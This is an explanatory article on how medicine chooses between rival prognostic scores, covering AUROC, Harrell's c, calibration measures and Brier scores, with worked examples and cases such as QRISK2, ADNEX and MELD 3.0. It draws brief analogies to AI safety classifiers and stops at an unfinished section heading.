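# How medicine chooses between rival prognostic scores, and what AI evaluation can borrow

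## What a prognostic score does and what makes one better than another

A prognostic score is a rule that turns facts about a patient into an estimated risk of a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years. Doctors use scores to decide which patients to treat and which to monitor, and to tell patients what to expect. Without a score, they rely on their own judgement. In advanced cancer, clinicians' estimates of survival are often inaccurate and too optimistic, according to the review *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (2026).

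Many conditions have far more scores than anyone needs. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) cite counts of more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and note that very few reach routine practice. Official bodies also disagree on which score to use. For cardiovascular risk, the American Heart Association recommends PREVENT, the European Society of Cardiology recommends SCORE2, and NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, recommends QRISK3. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) describe these recommendations in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, which tests all three scores on the same people.

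Choosing between rival scores requires a performance measure, and there are too many of those as well. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) review 32 measures and warn against 15 of them. AI developers face a similar choice between safety classifiers, the filters that score requests or outputs for harm.

### Scores and stages

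A prognostic score needs a starting state, an event to predict (the outcome) and a period in which the event may happen, according to Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues (2013) in *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*. QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, starts from a person without cardiovascular disease. It combines age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index and other facts such as family history and diabetes into a percentage chance of a first diagnosis of cardiovascular disease in the next ten years. Diagnostic models differ only in that they estimate the chance that a disease is already present. The methods for judging them are the same, and some of the clearest worked examples are diagnostic.

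A staging system is cruder. It sorts patients, usually people with cancer, into a few ordered groups with different outlooks, but doesn't give a percentage risk. In breast cancer, one simple scheme puts women with no affected lymph nodes in stage 1, those with one to three in stage 2 and those with more than three in stage 3.

The two kinds of rule overlap. The Nottingham Prognostic Index, a long-established breast cancer score, adds tumour size and grade to that same lymph-node stage. Researchers can also divide a score into risk groups. Steyerberg and colleagues are wary of this because the groups look tidy on a survival chart but hide how widely patients within them differ in when the event comes. They consider individual predictions more accurate, though groups can still help with treatment choices and trial design.

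### From an estimated risk to an action

A high risk is a reason to treat because people at high risk usually have more to gain. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. Someone at 40% drops to 30%, so treating 100 such people prevents ten events. Someone at 4% drops to 3%, so treating 100 of them prevents only one event, with the same side effects and cost. Somewhere between those two risks, the drug stops being worth taking. That point is the decision threshold, the estimated risk at or above which one acts.

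Choosing a risk threshold for treatment means weighing the benefit of treating someone who needs it against the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a diagnostic model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to choose more advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%. Among ten women who each have exactly that risk, on average one has cancer, so a surgeon who performs advanced surgery on all ten accepts nine needless operations for one that was needed. Anyone who picks 10% is therefore treating the benefit of the needed operation as nine times the harm of a needless one. Clinicians from several countries gave the team thresholds from 5%, which means accepting 19 needless operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting three for every two cancers. They were considering the same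 model and disease but disagreed about how bad each mistake is, and more patient data would not settle that disagreement.

Guidelines still set a fixed threshold. NICE once set its threshold for ten-year cardiovascular risk at 20%. *Stroke risk in older British men* gives later thresholds of 10% for NICE and 7.5% for the American cardiology guideline. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) argues that guidelines favour memorable round numbers, and that this exposes patients who fall between the round number and the best threshold to extra risk.

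### Two scores and 1,000 people

In an invented cohort of 1,000 people, 100 go on to have the event. The prevalence, the share of the cases studied that have the event, is therefore 10%. To choose between an old score and a new one, doctors run both on all 1,000 people. For each score, they flag everyone whose estimated risk is at or above the decision threshold of 20%.

| | Old score | New score |
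|---|---|---|
| Events flagged | 60 | 66 |
| Events missed | 40 | 34 |
| Non-events flagged | 180 | 216 |
| Non-events not flagged | 720 | 684 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 66% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 23.4% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the score flags, which is 60 of 100 for the old score and 66 of 100 for the new. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the score flags, which is 180 of 900 for the old score and 216 of 900 for the new. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the event, which is 60 of 240 for the old score and 66 of 282 for the new.

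So the new score detects six more events but produces 36 more false alarms. Its sensitivity is better, but it does worse on the other two measures. Counting correct classifications does not help much in choosing between them. The old score classifies 780 people correctly and the new one 750, but a rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly and miss every event.

Positive predictive value needs particular care because it changes with prevalence. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 people had the event, and the old score still flagged 60% of events and 20% of non-events. It would flag 6 people with the event and 198 without, so its positive predictive value would fall from 25% to about 3%. Positive predictive value can also be low at higher prevalence. *From biomarker discovery to prediction models* (2026), a review of tests for diabetes in pregnancy, gives the example of a model with 80%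 sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate at a prevalence of 15%. Only about 41% of the women it flags would have the condition.

False alarms can also do harm. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a score that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical care patients. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge, and the paper warns that such labels could make staff give up hope too early.

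The table is not enough to decide which score the doctors in the invented cohort should use. Finding six more events may or may not be worth 36 more false alarms. The new score may also be no better at distinguishing people who will have an event from those who won't. Its estimates may simply be higher, so that more people in both groups exceed the 20% threshold. Doctors could lower the old score's threshold so that it also flags 282 people, but the table does not show how many events it would then find.

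### Four meanings of "better"

"Score B is better than score A" can mean any of four things, and a comparison of two cardiovascular scores in Britain provides figures for each. For years NICE recommended a version of the Framingham equation, which came from the United States. The rival score, QRISK2, was built on British general practice records. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested both scores on the records of about two million patients.

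One claim is that B has better discrimination, meaning it more reliably gives higher scores to people who go on to have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a random person with the event scores higher than a random person without it. Among men aged 35 to 74, Collins and Altman found an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.750 for Framingham, a small but real difference.

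B's percentages may also be closer to the truth. If a score gives 100 people a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. This agreement between predicted and observed risk is called calibration. In this comparison, Framingham overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at all ages, while QRISK2 stayed close to the observed risk except in the top tenth of patients.

Out of every 1,000 men, 54 had an event during follow-up (a median of under six years across the whole study). At the 20% threshold, Framingham flagged 206 men and caught 27 of the 54, while QRISK2 flagged 110 and caught 18. With its threshold lowered to 15%, QRISK2 flagged 191 men and also caught 27. Framingham's higher sensitivity at the 20% threshold therefore came from its inflated estimates, a possibility that the invented cohort leaves open.

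Another claim is that B moves people to more suitable categories. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2008) looked at 112,156 patients whom Framingham put at high risk, meaning 20% or more over ten years. QRISK2 would move 46,094 of them to low risk, and their observed ten-year risk was 16.6%, below the threshold. Another 11,962 patients were at high risk on QRISK2 but low risk on Framingham, and their observed risk was 23.3%, above the threshold. On average, then, QRISK2 classified both groups correctly. This is decent evidence, but the team that built QRISK2 ran the comparison, and a risk of 16.6% still means that about one in six of the people who lost their high-risk label would have an event within ten years.

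The last claim is that B leads to better decisions. This is the claim a patient cares about, and unlike the other three, it requires a weight for each kind of mistake. Net benefit subtracts false positives from true positives, with the false positives weighted according to the decision threshold. Collins and Altman found that, at the 20% threshold, QRISK2's gain in net benefit over Framingham was equivalent to identifying five more cases per 1,000 men with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

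Holmberg and Vickers (2013), in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Decision-Making*, argue that neither good calibration nor a high AUROC is enough to show that a model improves decisions. In their example, breast screening programmes invite women mainly by age and rarely use a risk score, because differences in risk between women would have to be very large to justify screening some more intensively than others. A new breast cancer score could rank women better than the old one and estimate their risks more accurately without changing who gets a mammogram.

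QRISK2 was an easy case because it came out ahead on all four claims, but ADNEX is harder. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, and found 23% more cancers than it predicted. They then recalibrated the model, adjusting its risk estimates to fit these patients without changing how it ranked them. Because the ranking was the same, the AUROC stayed at 0.911, while calibration improved a great deal. But the higher estimates also put more women above the 10% threshold, and many of them had benign tumours. Sensitivity rose from 95% to 98%, the false-positive rate rose from 36% to 59%, and the share of women classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%. Net benefit hardly changed, going from 0.443 to 0.444.

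Choosing by the share of correct classifications would have meant keeping the model with the wrong percentages and rejecting the corrected one. Van Calster and colleagues blame the measure, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad, whereas a 10% threshold makes sense only if a missed cancer is much worse.

Each of these claims also depends on the data behind it. In development, researchers choose a score's predictors and fit their weights to a set of patients. Internal validation checks the finished score on the population it came from, for instance by resampling the same patients. External validation tests it on people from a different place, time or setting, as Collins and Altman did when they tested QRISK2 on a database its developers had not used. Evidence from new hospitals deserves more weight because scores often look excellent in the data used to develop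 them but, as Collins and colleagues warn, do much worse elsewhere, sometimes even with other patients from the same population.

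## Discrimination and the c-statistic

A score's AUROC is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly, where each pair consists of one person who had the event and one who did not. Many medical papers call this number the c-statistic, short for concordance statistic. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among British men, QRISK2 ranked about 77 of every 100 pairs correctly, and Framingham 75.

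### Six patients

Suppose a score gives six patients the following risks of dying within ten years, and two of them die.

| Patient | Estimated risk | Died within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes |
| B | 25% | No |
| C | 20% | Yes |
| D | 12% | No |
| E | 8% | No |
| F | 3% | No |

Two deaths and four survivors make eight pairs. A's risk is higher than that of all four survivors, so all four of A's pairs are correct. C's risk is higher than that of D, E and F but lower than B's, so three of C's four pairs are correct. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. (A tie counts as half a correct pair.)

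Cook (2007) warns in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* against reading the c-statistic as the share of people classified correctly or as the chance that someone with a high score will have the event.

Counting pairs requires no decision threshold, but trying every threshold in turn gives the same number. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at each threshold, and the area under it is called the AUROC. In the example, a threshold above 40% flags nobody, so both rates are zero. Lowering it to 40% flags A, which raises sensitivity to 1/2. Lowering it to 25% also flags B, a false alarm, which raises the false-positive rate to 1/4. Lowering it to 20% flags C, and sensitivity reaches 1. Any lower threshold only adds false alarms. The area under the curve is made up of a rectangle 1/4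 wide and 1/2 high and another 3/4 wide and 1 high, so it is 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, the same as the share of correct pairs.

Two scores can have the same area under differently shaped ROC curves. One may find more events at low false-positive rates, which matters for a safety classifier that must block very few harmless requests. Van Calster and colleagues still see little use in printing the curve, partly because readers cannot easily tell which threshold each point represents.

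### When some outcomes are not yet known

Follow-up is rarely as complete as in the table. People move away, or the study ends while most participants are still alive. Frank Harrell and colleagues extended the c-statistic to such data in 1982. Harrell's c uses a pair only if it is clear which of the two people had the event first.

Suppose A died after two years and C after five. B and F were alive at ten years, D left the study after three years, and E left after four. A died while the other five were still under observation, so A forms five usable pairs, and A had the higher predicted risk in all of them. The pair of A and C was excluded from the simple AUROC because both died, but it counts here because A died first. C forms usable pairs with B, which the score ranked wrongly, and with F, which it ranked correctly. Nobody knows whether D or E outlived C, so those pairs are excluded. Six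 of the seven usable pairs are correct, so Harrell's c is 0.857.

### Only the order counts

Dividing all six patients' risks by 100 would give A a risk of 0.4% and F a risk of 0.03%. Every pair would keep its order, so the AUROC would still be 0.875. Van Calster and colleagues make this point with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Dividing its estimates by 100 would put even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer below the threshold for advanced surgery, but would not change the AUROC.

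Cook gives the example of a model that assigns a risk of 0.52 to everyone who will have the event and 0.51 to everyone else. Its c-statistic is a perfect 1, although the risks it predicts are of little use. The c-statistic doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two people's predicted risks, so distinguishing 1.0% from 1.1% can count as much as distinguishing 5% from 20%, even though only the second distinction is likely to affect treatment.

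A score that gives everyone their exact true risk can still have a mediocre c-statistic. If everyone's true risk is 10%, the correct score gives everyone 10%, so every pair is a tie and the c-statistic is 0.5. The best possible value depends on how widely true risks differ. Cook calculates that in a population with an average ten-year risk of 2.5%, where one person in a hundred is above 23%, a perfectly calibrated model can reach a c-statistic of 0.89. With an average of 10% and one person in a hundred above 40%, it can reach only 0.76, which would be a fairly poor result in the first population. Comparing two scores by their c-statistics is therefore safe only when both were tested on the same people.

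### Why a good new marker barely moves it

Much of the work on prognostic scores consists of adding a new marker, usually a blood test, to an existing score. Researchers often have strong evidence that the marker is associated with the disease, but find that adding it hardly changes the c-statistic.

Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, explain why. The odds ratio compares the odds of having the marker among people with the event to the odds among people without it. An odds ratio of 3 is strong by the standards of epidemiology, and is about what oestrogen replacement therapy, taken without a second hormone, has for cancer of the womb lining. For a marker that is simply present or absent, the odds ratio depends on sensitivity and the false-positive rate:

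odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − false-positive rate) / false-positive rate]

If the marker is present in 10% of people without the event, the second bracket is 9. For an odds ratio of 3, the first bracket must then be 1/3, so the sensitivity is 25% and the marker misses three-quarters of the events. A marker with the same odds ratio that detects 80% of events also flags almost 60% of people without the event.

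Continuous measurements, such as a concentration in the blood, do little better. Pepe and colleagues compare people one standard deviation above the average with people one standard deviation below it. Even if the odds ratio between the two groups is 16, a threshold that flags 10% of people without the event misses more than 40% of the people who have it.

Improving discrimination with a new marker is even harder when a score already exists. Suppose a marker follows a bell curve with the same spread in people with and without the event. Its AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A marker with an odds ratio of 3 on Pepe and colleagues' scale has a gap of 0.55 and, on its own, an AUROC of 0.65. If the marker is independent of the existing score, their combined gap is the square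 root of the sum of their squared gaps.

A score with an AUROC of 0.78 has a gap of 1.09. Adding the marker, which has a gap of 0.55, raises this to √(1.09² + 0.55²) = 1.22, which is an AUROC of about 0.81. The same marker would raise a score with an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.91, although it lifts random guessing from 0.50 to 0.65 and carries the same information in both cases.

Real markers often overlap with what the score already contains, so they add even less. In data on pancreatic cancer, Pepe and colleagues added a second blood marker, CA-125, to a first, CA-19-9. CA-125 had an odds ratio of 2.54 after adjusting for CA-19-9, and the association was statistically significant (p = 0.002). But at a false-positive rate of 5%, adding CA-125 raised the share of cancers detected only from 68% to 71%.

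Cook found the same pattern in risk factors that doctors already rely on. The Women's Health Study followed 26,901 initially healthy women for an average of ten years. The c-statistic for cardiovascular disease was 0.70 using age alone and 0.76 using age, blood pressure and smoking. Adding any one of three cholesterol measurements raised it only to 0.77. A score limited to factors that clearly improved the c-statistic would have left out cholesterol, even though the same data linked it strongly to disease.

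The two papers agree on the arithmetic but draw opposite conclusions. Pepe and colleagues conclude from the small change in the ROC curve that most markers are too weak to classify individuals, and that researchers should stop presenting odds ratios as if they showed otherwise. Cook concludes that the c-statistic is too insensitive for choosing what goes into a risk score. A marker that triples risk can move a patient's ten-year risk from 8% to 24%, which would have changed the treatment recommended under the American guidelines of the time.

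As Cook points out, a marker that raises a patient's predicted risk from 8% to 24% tells that patient something important. But the same marker can move another patient from 1% to 3% without changing their treatment. In the Women's Health Study, a model without HDL cholesterol put about 87% of the women below 5% risk. A marker's usefulness therefore depends on how many people are close enough to a threshold for it to change their treatment, which the c-statistic doesn't measure. Cook proposed counting the people who move between risk categories, which is the idea behind the net reclassification improvement.

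### Rare events

Another complaint about the AUROC is that it makes scores for rare events look better than they are. In a population of 100,000 people, of whom 100 will have the event, a score might find 80% of events at a threshold with a false-positive rate of 5%. Such a score would typically have an AUROC of about 0.96. At that threshold, it would flag 80 people who will have the event and 4,995 who won't, so fewer than 2% of those flagged will have it. The AUROC does not reflect this because it depends only on sensitivity and the false-positive rate and, unlike positive predictive value, does not change with prevalence.

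Several researchers therefore prefer the precision-recall curve when events are rare. It plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises the result. In the example, the low precision would lower the curve and make the problem visible. Supporters of the AUPRC also object that the AUROC does not reflect how serious each kind of error is.

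In a review for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods, Van Calster and colleagues reject both arguments and find "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". A measure of discrimination should show how well a score separates people with the event from people without it, and the AUROC does that at any prevalence. How rare an event is and how harmful it is to miss one are separate facts, so a measure does not account for that harm just because it responds to rarity. In their view, the AUPRC is lower for rare events because it measures something different, and the lower value is not evidence that the AUROC was too high.

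They also object to the AUPRC itself. It ignores true negatives, the people correctly classified as not having the event, who usually matter in medicine. Unlike the AUROC, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly, it has no simple interpretation. It also changes with prevalence. A useless score has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so 0.30 would be worthless where 30% of people have the event and impressive where 1% do. For ADNEX, tested on women of whom about half had cancer, the AUROC (0.91) and AUPRC (0.89) were nearly equal. The published version of the review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes the AUROC but not the AUPRC in its short list of essential measures.

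The STRATOS group has the better argument about what the AUROC means, but supporters of precision-recall curves have a real concern. A clinic that has to follow up 63 people to find one event needs to know that before it adopts the score. But because the clinic will use one threshold, or a narrow range of them, it can learn more from the positive predictive value there than from the area under a curve, which averages over thresholds nobody would choose.

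A compromise is to measure the area under only the relevant part of the ROC curve. Pepe and colleagues think this is probably the better way to compare screening tests, because a programme for healthy people has to keep false alarms very low. But Van Calster and colleagues argue that there is no principled place to cut the curve, because the lowest acceptable sensitivity or specificity depends on prevalence and on the other error rate.

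### Who gets the next liver

Some decisions depend on ranking patients. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) distinguish decisions that doctors can make separately for each patient from those that allocate a limited number of places, such as intensive care beds. They argue that the AUROC and the AUPRC both suit the second kind when the number of places is not known in advance. Neither measure suits a doctor who treats every patient above a fixed risk.

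Donated livers are scarce, and the American system tries to minimise deaths on the waiting list by "moving the sickest patients to the head of the line" (Stanford Medicine, *New scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants*, 2022). It ranks most adults by MELD, the model for end-stage liver disease, which turns blood test results into a score from 6 to 40. A higher score means a higher risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Blood type, distance from the donor hospital and waiting time also affect who receives an offer, and a few patients with the most urgent conditions go ahead of everyone else. Dividing every patient's estimated risk by 100 would not change the order of the queue, so the AUROC's main weakness, that it ignores whether the risk estimates are too high or too low, does little harm here.

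The network that runs the system adopted MELD in 2002 and a version that included blood sodium, MELD-Na, in 2016. Both versions put women at a disadvantage. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), a briefing for the network's board, explains that the score estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which can make their kidneys look healthier than they are. Women received 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function. This moved women down the queue, which would not have happened if the score had underestimated everyone's risk equally.

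In *MELD 3.0*, Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) built the replacement from national records of patients who joined the waiting list between 2016 and 2018. The new formula adds 1.33 points for women. For a man with a normal level of the blood protein albumin, a creatinine level about 13% higher would add the same 1.33 points. The formula also includes albumin for the first time and limits the points very high creatinine can add.

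The c-statistic for death within 90 days was 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. The new score therefore ranked about seven more pairs correctly in every 1,000, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The earlier change from MELD to MELD-Na had raised the c-statistic by a similar amount, from 0.868 to 0.877.

The gain of 0.007 in the overall c-statistic is small and doesn't show which patients benefited. Among the patients who died, a net 14.9% of women moved to a higher score band under MELD 3.0, compared with 4.1% of men. Kim and colleagues also simulated the allocation of livers under each score and found 7,788 deaths on the waiting list with MELD 3.0 and 7,850 with MELD-Na, a reduction of less than 1%. A separate simulation for the network found little change in overall death or transplant rates but predicted that the new score would equalise transplant rates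 between the sexes. Greater equality between the sexes was the stronger reason to switch, and the overall c-statistic barely reflected it. The board approved MELD 3.0 in June 2022, and it came into use on July 13, 2023, according to HRSA's *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*, a US government notice.

Tests on other patients have mostly favoured MELD 3.0, by small margins. In *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, it predicted deaths on the waiting list best, but its lead over MELD-Na could have been chance (p = 0.14). *Clinical decision instruments for predicting mortality in patients with cirrhosis* reports an AUROC of 0.715 for MELD 3.0, 0.020 above MELD-Na, in predicting death within 30 days among emergency department patients with cirrhosis.

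In October 2025, Tanaka, Lai and colleagues proposed a further update, MELD 3.1, in *MELD 3.i*. The new version gives more weight to female sex. Among patients who joined the list after the 2023 switch, it had a c-statistic of 0.7195, against 0.7152 for MELD 3.0. Both figures are far below the 0.869 that MELD 3.0 achieved in the original study. The patients and the circumstances had changed, so the drop does not by itself show that the formula has become worse.

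Goudsmit, Putter and van Hoek (2022), in *The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease 3.0*, accept that discrimination matters for ranking patients but object that the original paper claimed "more accurate mortality prediction" without reporting calibration. The MELD 3.0 team agreed that calibration is important and replied that it had examined this in preliminary work. Calibration errors affect the waiting list only if they change the order of patients, as they did for women under the old score. They matter more to a patient deciding whether to accept a poor-quality liver now or wait for a better one, because that choice depends on the actual risk of dying while waiting.

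## Calibration and overall accuracy of estimated risks

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains that researchers distinguish four levels of calibration (mean, weak, moderate and strong), and that a score that reaches one level also reaches every level below it.

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX ranked patients well (AUROC 0.91) but underestimated their risks when Ceusters, Van Calster and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models*. Its developers had built it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The 2024 study tested it on 894 consecutive women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour between 2015 and 2019, at five oncology centres and one other hospital in four countries. Laboratory examination of the tumours showed that 434 of the women had cancer.

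### Mean calibration: is the average right?

Mean calibration compares the average estimated risk with the share of people who had the event. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio. The expected number of events is the sum of everyone's estimated risks, so ten people at 20% contribute two expected events. A ratio above 1 means the score underestimates risk on average, and one below 1 means it overestimates risk. ADNEX's estimates added up to about 353 cancers, compared with 434 observed, so its ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29).

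The calibration intercept measures the same error on the scale of log odds. A risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Researchers find the constant that best fits the outcomes when added to every patient's log odds. The ideal is 0, and a positive number means underestimation. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. A woman with an estimated risk of 10% has odds of 0.11, and the correction raises them to 0.25, a risk of 20%. A surgeon who applied the usual 10% threshold to the original estimates would have chosen conservative surgery for some women whose risk was nearly 20%.

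Mean calibration is a weak test, because a score whose estimates are far too high for half the patients and far too low for the other half can still have a ratio of observed to expected events of exactly 1.

### Weak calibration: are the estimates too extreme?

Weak calibration also requires the estimates to have the right spread. Researchers fit a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a single predictor:

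log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the estimated risk

The multiplier b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. If a is 0 and the slope is 0.5, the log odds are halved, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A patient with an estimated risk of 90% has odds of 9, which become 3, so the true risk is about 75%. Similarly, an estimate of 10% should have been 25%. A slope below 1 therefore means that the estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average.

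Low slopes often come from overfitting, where a model is too complicated for the amount of data and fits quirks of the patients it was built on. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for blocked coronary arteries built at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its slope was 0.63, so its estimates were too extreme, and its intercept was −1.04, so they were also too high. The disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, so one might have expected the estimates to be too low.

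A 2026 study of psychiatric inpatients, *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, reported a calibration slope of 2.69 for its hierarchical model. The model's risk estimates were therefore much too close together, rather than too extreme.

ADNEX's calibration slope was 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so the spread of its estimated risks was about right. The main problem was that the estimates were generally too low.

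### Moderate calibration: is each level of risk right?

Moderate calibration requires the estimated and observed risks to agree at every level of risk. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee this, because the errors may follow a curve that a straight line misses.

Researchers check calibration by plotting estimated risk on the horizontal axis against the observed share of events on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated score follows the diagonal. Few patients have exactly the same estimate, so researchers either sort them into groups, often tenths of the sample, or draw a smooth curve through the outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the curve because one group can contain people with very different estimates. A precise curve needs a lot of data, and one suggested minimum is 200 people with the event and 200 without. ADNEX's curve lay almost entirely above the diagonal,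 so the model underestimated risk at nearly every level.

The plot also shows whether an error falls where it could change a decision. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a score for people with iron deficiency anaemia. The score was accurate up to a risk of about 17%, but only about 20% of people with an estimate of 30% had cancer. About 92% of patients were in the accurate range. The rest belonged in the highest risk group whether their risk was 20% or 30%, so the error would mislead them about their chances but not change their group.

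### Why the Hosmer-Lemeshow test fell from favour

Many papers replace the plot with a p-value from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The researcher sorts patients into groups by estimated risk, usually ten, and compares the observed events with the expected events in each. A group of n people with an average estimated risk of p contributes

(observed events − expected events)² / [n × p × (1 − p)]

and a large total gives a small p-value, which counts as evidence of poor calibration.

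But the total depends heavily on the size of the study. Suppose a group has an average estimated risk of 10%, and 12% of its members have the event. With 100 people in the group, the contribution is 4/9, or about 0.4, which is negligible. With 10,000 people, it is 40,000/900, or about 44, which is enough on its own to make the score fail. The score is wrong by two percentage points in both cases. A bad score can therefore pass the test in a small study, and a score with only a trivial error can fail it in a very large one. The p-value also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of groups.

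Other tests detect errors somewhat more often than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. In simulations for *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) found that the EDGE test detected an average error of one percentage point 40% of the time, compared with 35% for Hosmer-Lemeshow. Ebrahim recommends EDGE and two other tests for routine checks. Van Calster and colleagues are more sceptical of testing in general, with reason, because a p-value doesn't measure how large the error is, whichever test is used.

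### Expected calibration error and its groups

Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). It also starts from groups, but measures the size of the error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of people in the group) × |average estimated risk − observed share of events|

The expected calibration error (ECE) can change with how patients are grouped, even when the score and the patients stay the same. Suppose a score gives 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 30%, and 20 patients in each set have the event. If each set is its own group, the estimates are off by ten percentage points in both, so the ECE is 0.10. If all 200 patients are in one group, the average estimate and the observed share are both 20%, so the ECE is 0.

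In small groups, chance alone also makes the observed share differ from the true risk. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets of 1,000 people each and calculated the ECE of the true probabilities, which averaged 0.033 when it should have been 0. An ECE of 0.03 in a study of that size is therefore no evidence of miscalibration. ADNEX's ECE of 0.091 was well above that.

The integrated calibration index (ICI) averages the gap between each estimate and the smoothed curve, so it needs no groups, but its value depends on how the researcher draws the curve. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* reviews an approach that needs neither groups nor smoothing. The researcher orders patients from lowest to highest estimated risk and keeps a running total of outcomes minus estimates, divided by the number of patients. For a calibrated score, the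 total stays close to zero. In the example of 200 people, the total climbs to 0.05 after the first 100 and returns to zero by the end, so the error that cancelled out in the single group is visible halfway through.

### Strong calibration and subgroups

A score can pass all these checks and still be wrong for identifiable groups of patients. Suppose a score that takes sex into account gives 100 men and 100 women the same 20% risk, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women have the event. The overall rate is 20%, as predicted, but the score underestimates the men's risk and overestimates the women's.

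Strong calibration requires the estimated risk to be right for every combination of the score's predictors. Ten yes-or-no predictors make 1,024 combinations, and no ordinary study has enough patients to check each one. "Strong calibration occurs only in utopia", according to the title of an abstract by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues in the conference collection *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*.

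Researchers can still draw separate calibration plots for the subgroups that matter most. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX in women before and after the menopause. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compares the calibration of a model already in use across race, gender, hospital and type of insurance.

### The Brier score and log loss

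Good calibration does not make a score useful. A score that gave everyone the prevalence would be moderately calibrated and would tell doctors nothing about who was at higher risk. Measures of overall accuracy respond to both calibration and discrimination because they compare each person's estimated risk with what happened to that person. The two most common are

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

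log loss = −average of [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the estimated risk, and y is 1 for a person who had the event and 0 for anyone else. Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect. These are the results for the six patients used earlier to calculate the AUROC:

| Patient | Estimated risk | Died | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| B | 25% | No | 0.063 | 0.288 |
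| C | 20% | Yes | 0.640 | 1.609 |
| D | 12% | No | 0.014 | 0.128 |
| E | 8% | No | 0.006 | 0.083 |
| F | 3% | No | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| Average | | | 0.181 | 0.509 |

The prognostic score does better than giving all six patients the prevalence of 33% as their estimated risk, which would produce a Brier score of 0.222 and a log loss of 0.637. Dividing each of its estimated risks by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.875 but raises the Brier score to 0.331 and the log loss to 1.96. The log loss rises more steeply because it has no upper limit. A single death in a patient with an estimated risk of 0% would make it infinite, whereas the squared error for one patient cannot exceed 1.

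A Brier score is hard to interpret without the prevalence. Assigning everyone a risk equal to the prevalence gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half the people have the event, but only about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the prognostic score's Brier score by the one obtained from assigning everyone the prevalence, then subtracting the result from 1. It is about 0.19 for the six patients and was 0.47 for ADNEX. Researchers disagree about whether a better Brier score leads to better decisions.

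Overall accuracy and calibration can favour different models. In the self-harm study, the hierarchical model had a better Brier score than a simple logistic regression (0.141 against 0.191) but a worse ECE (0.118 against 0.099). The confidence intervals overlapped, so neither difference is certain, but reporting only one measure would have hidden the conflict.

### Proper measures

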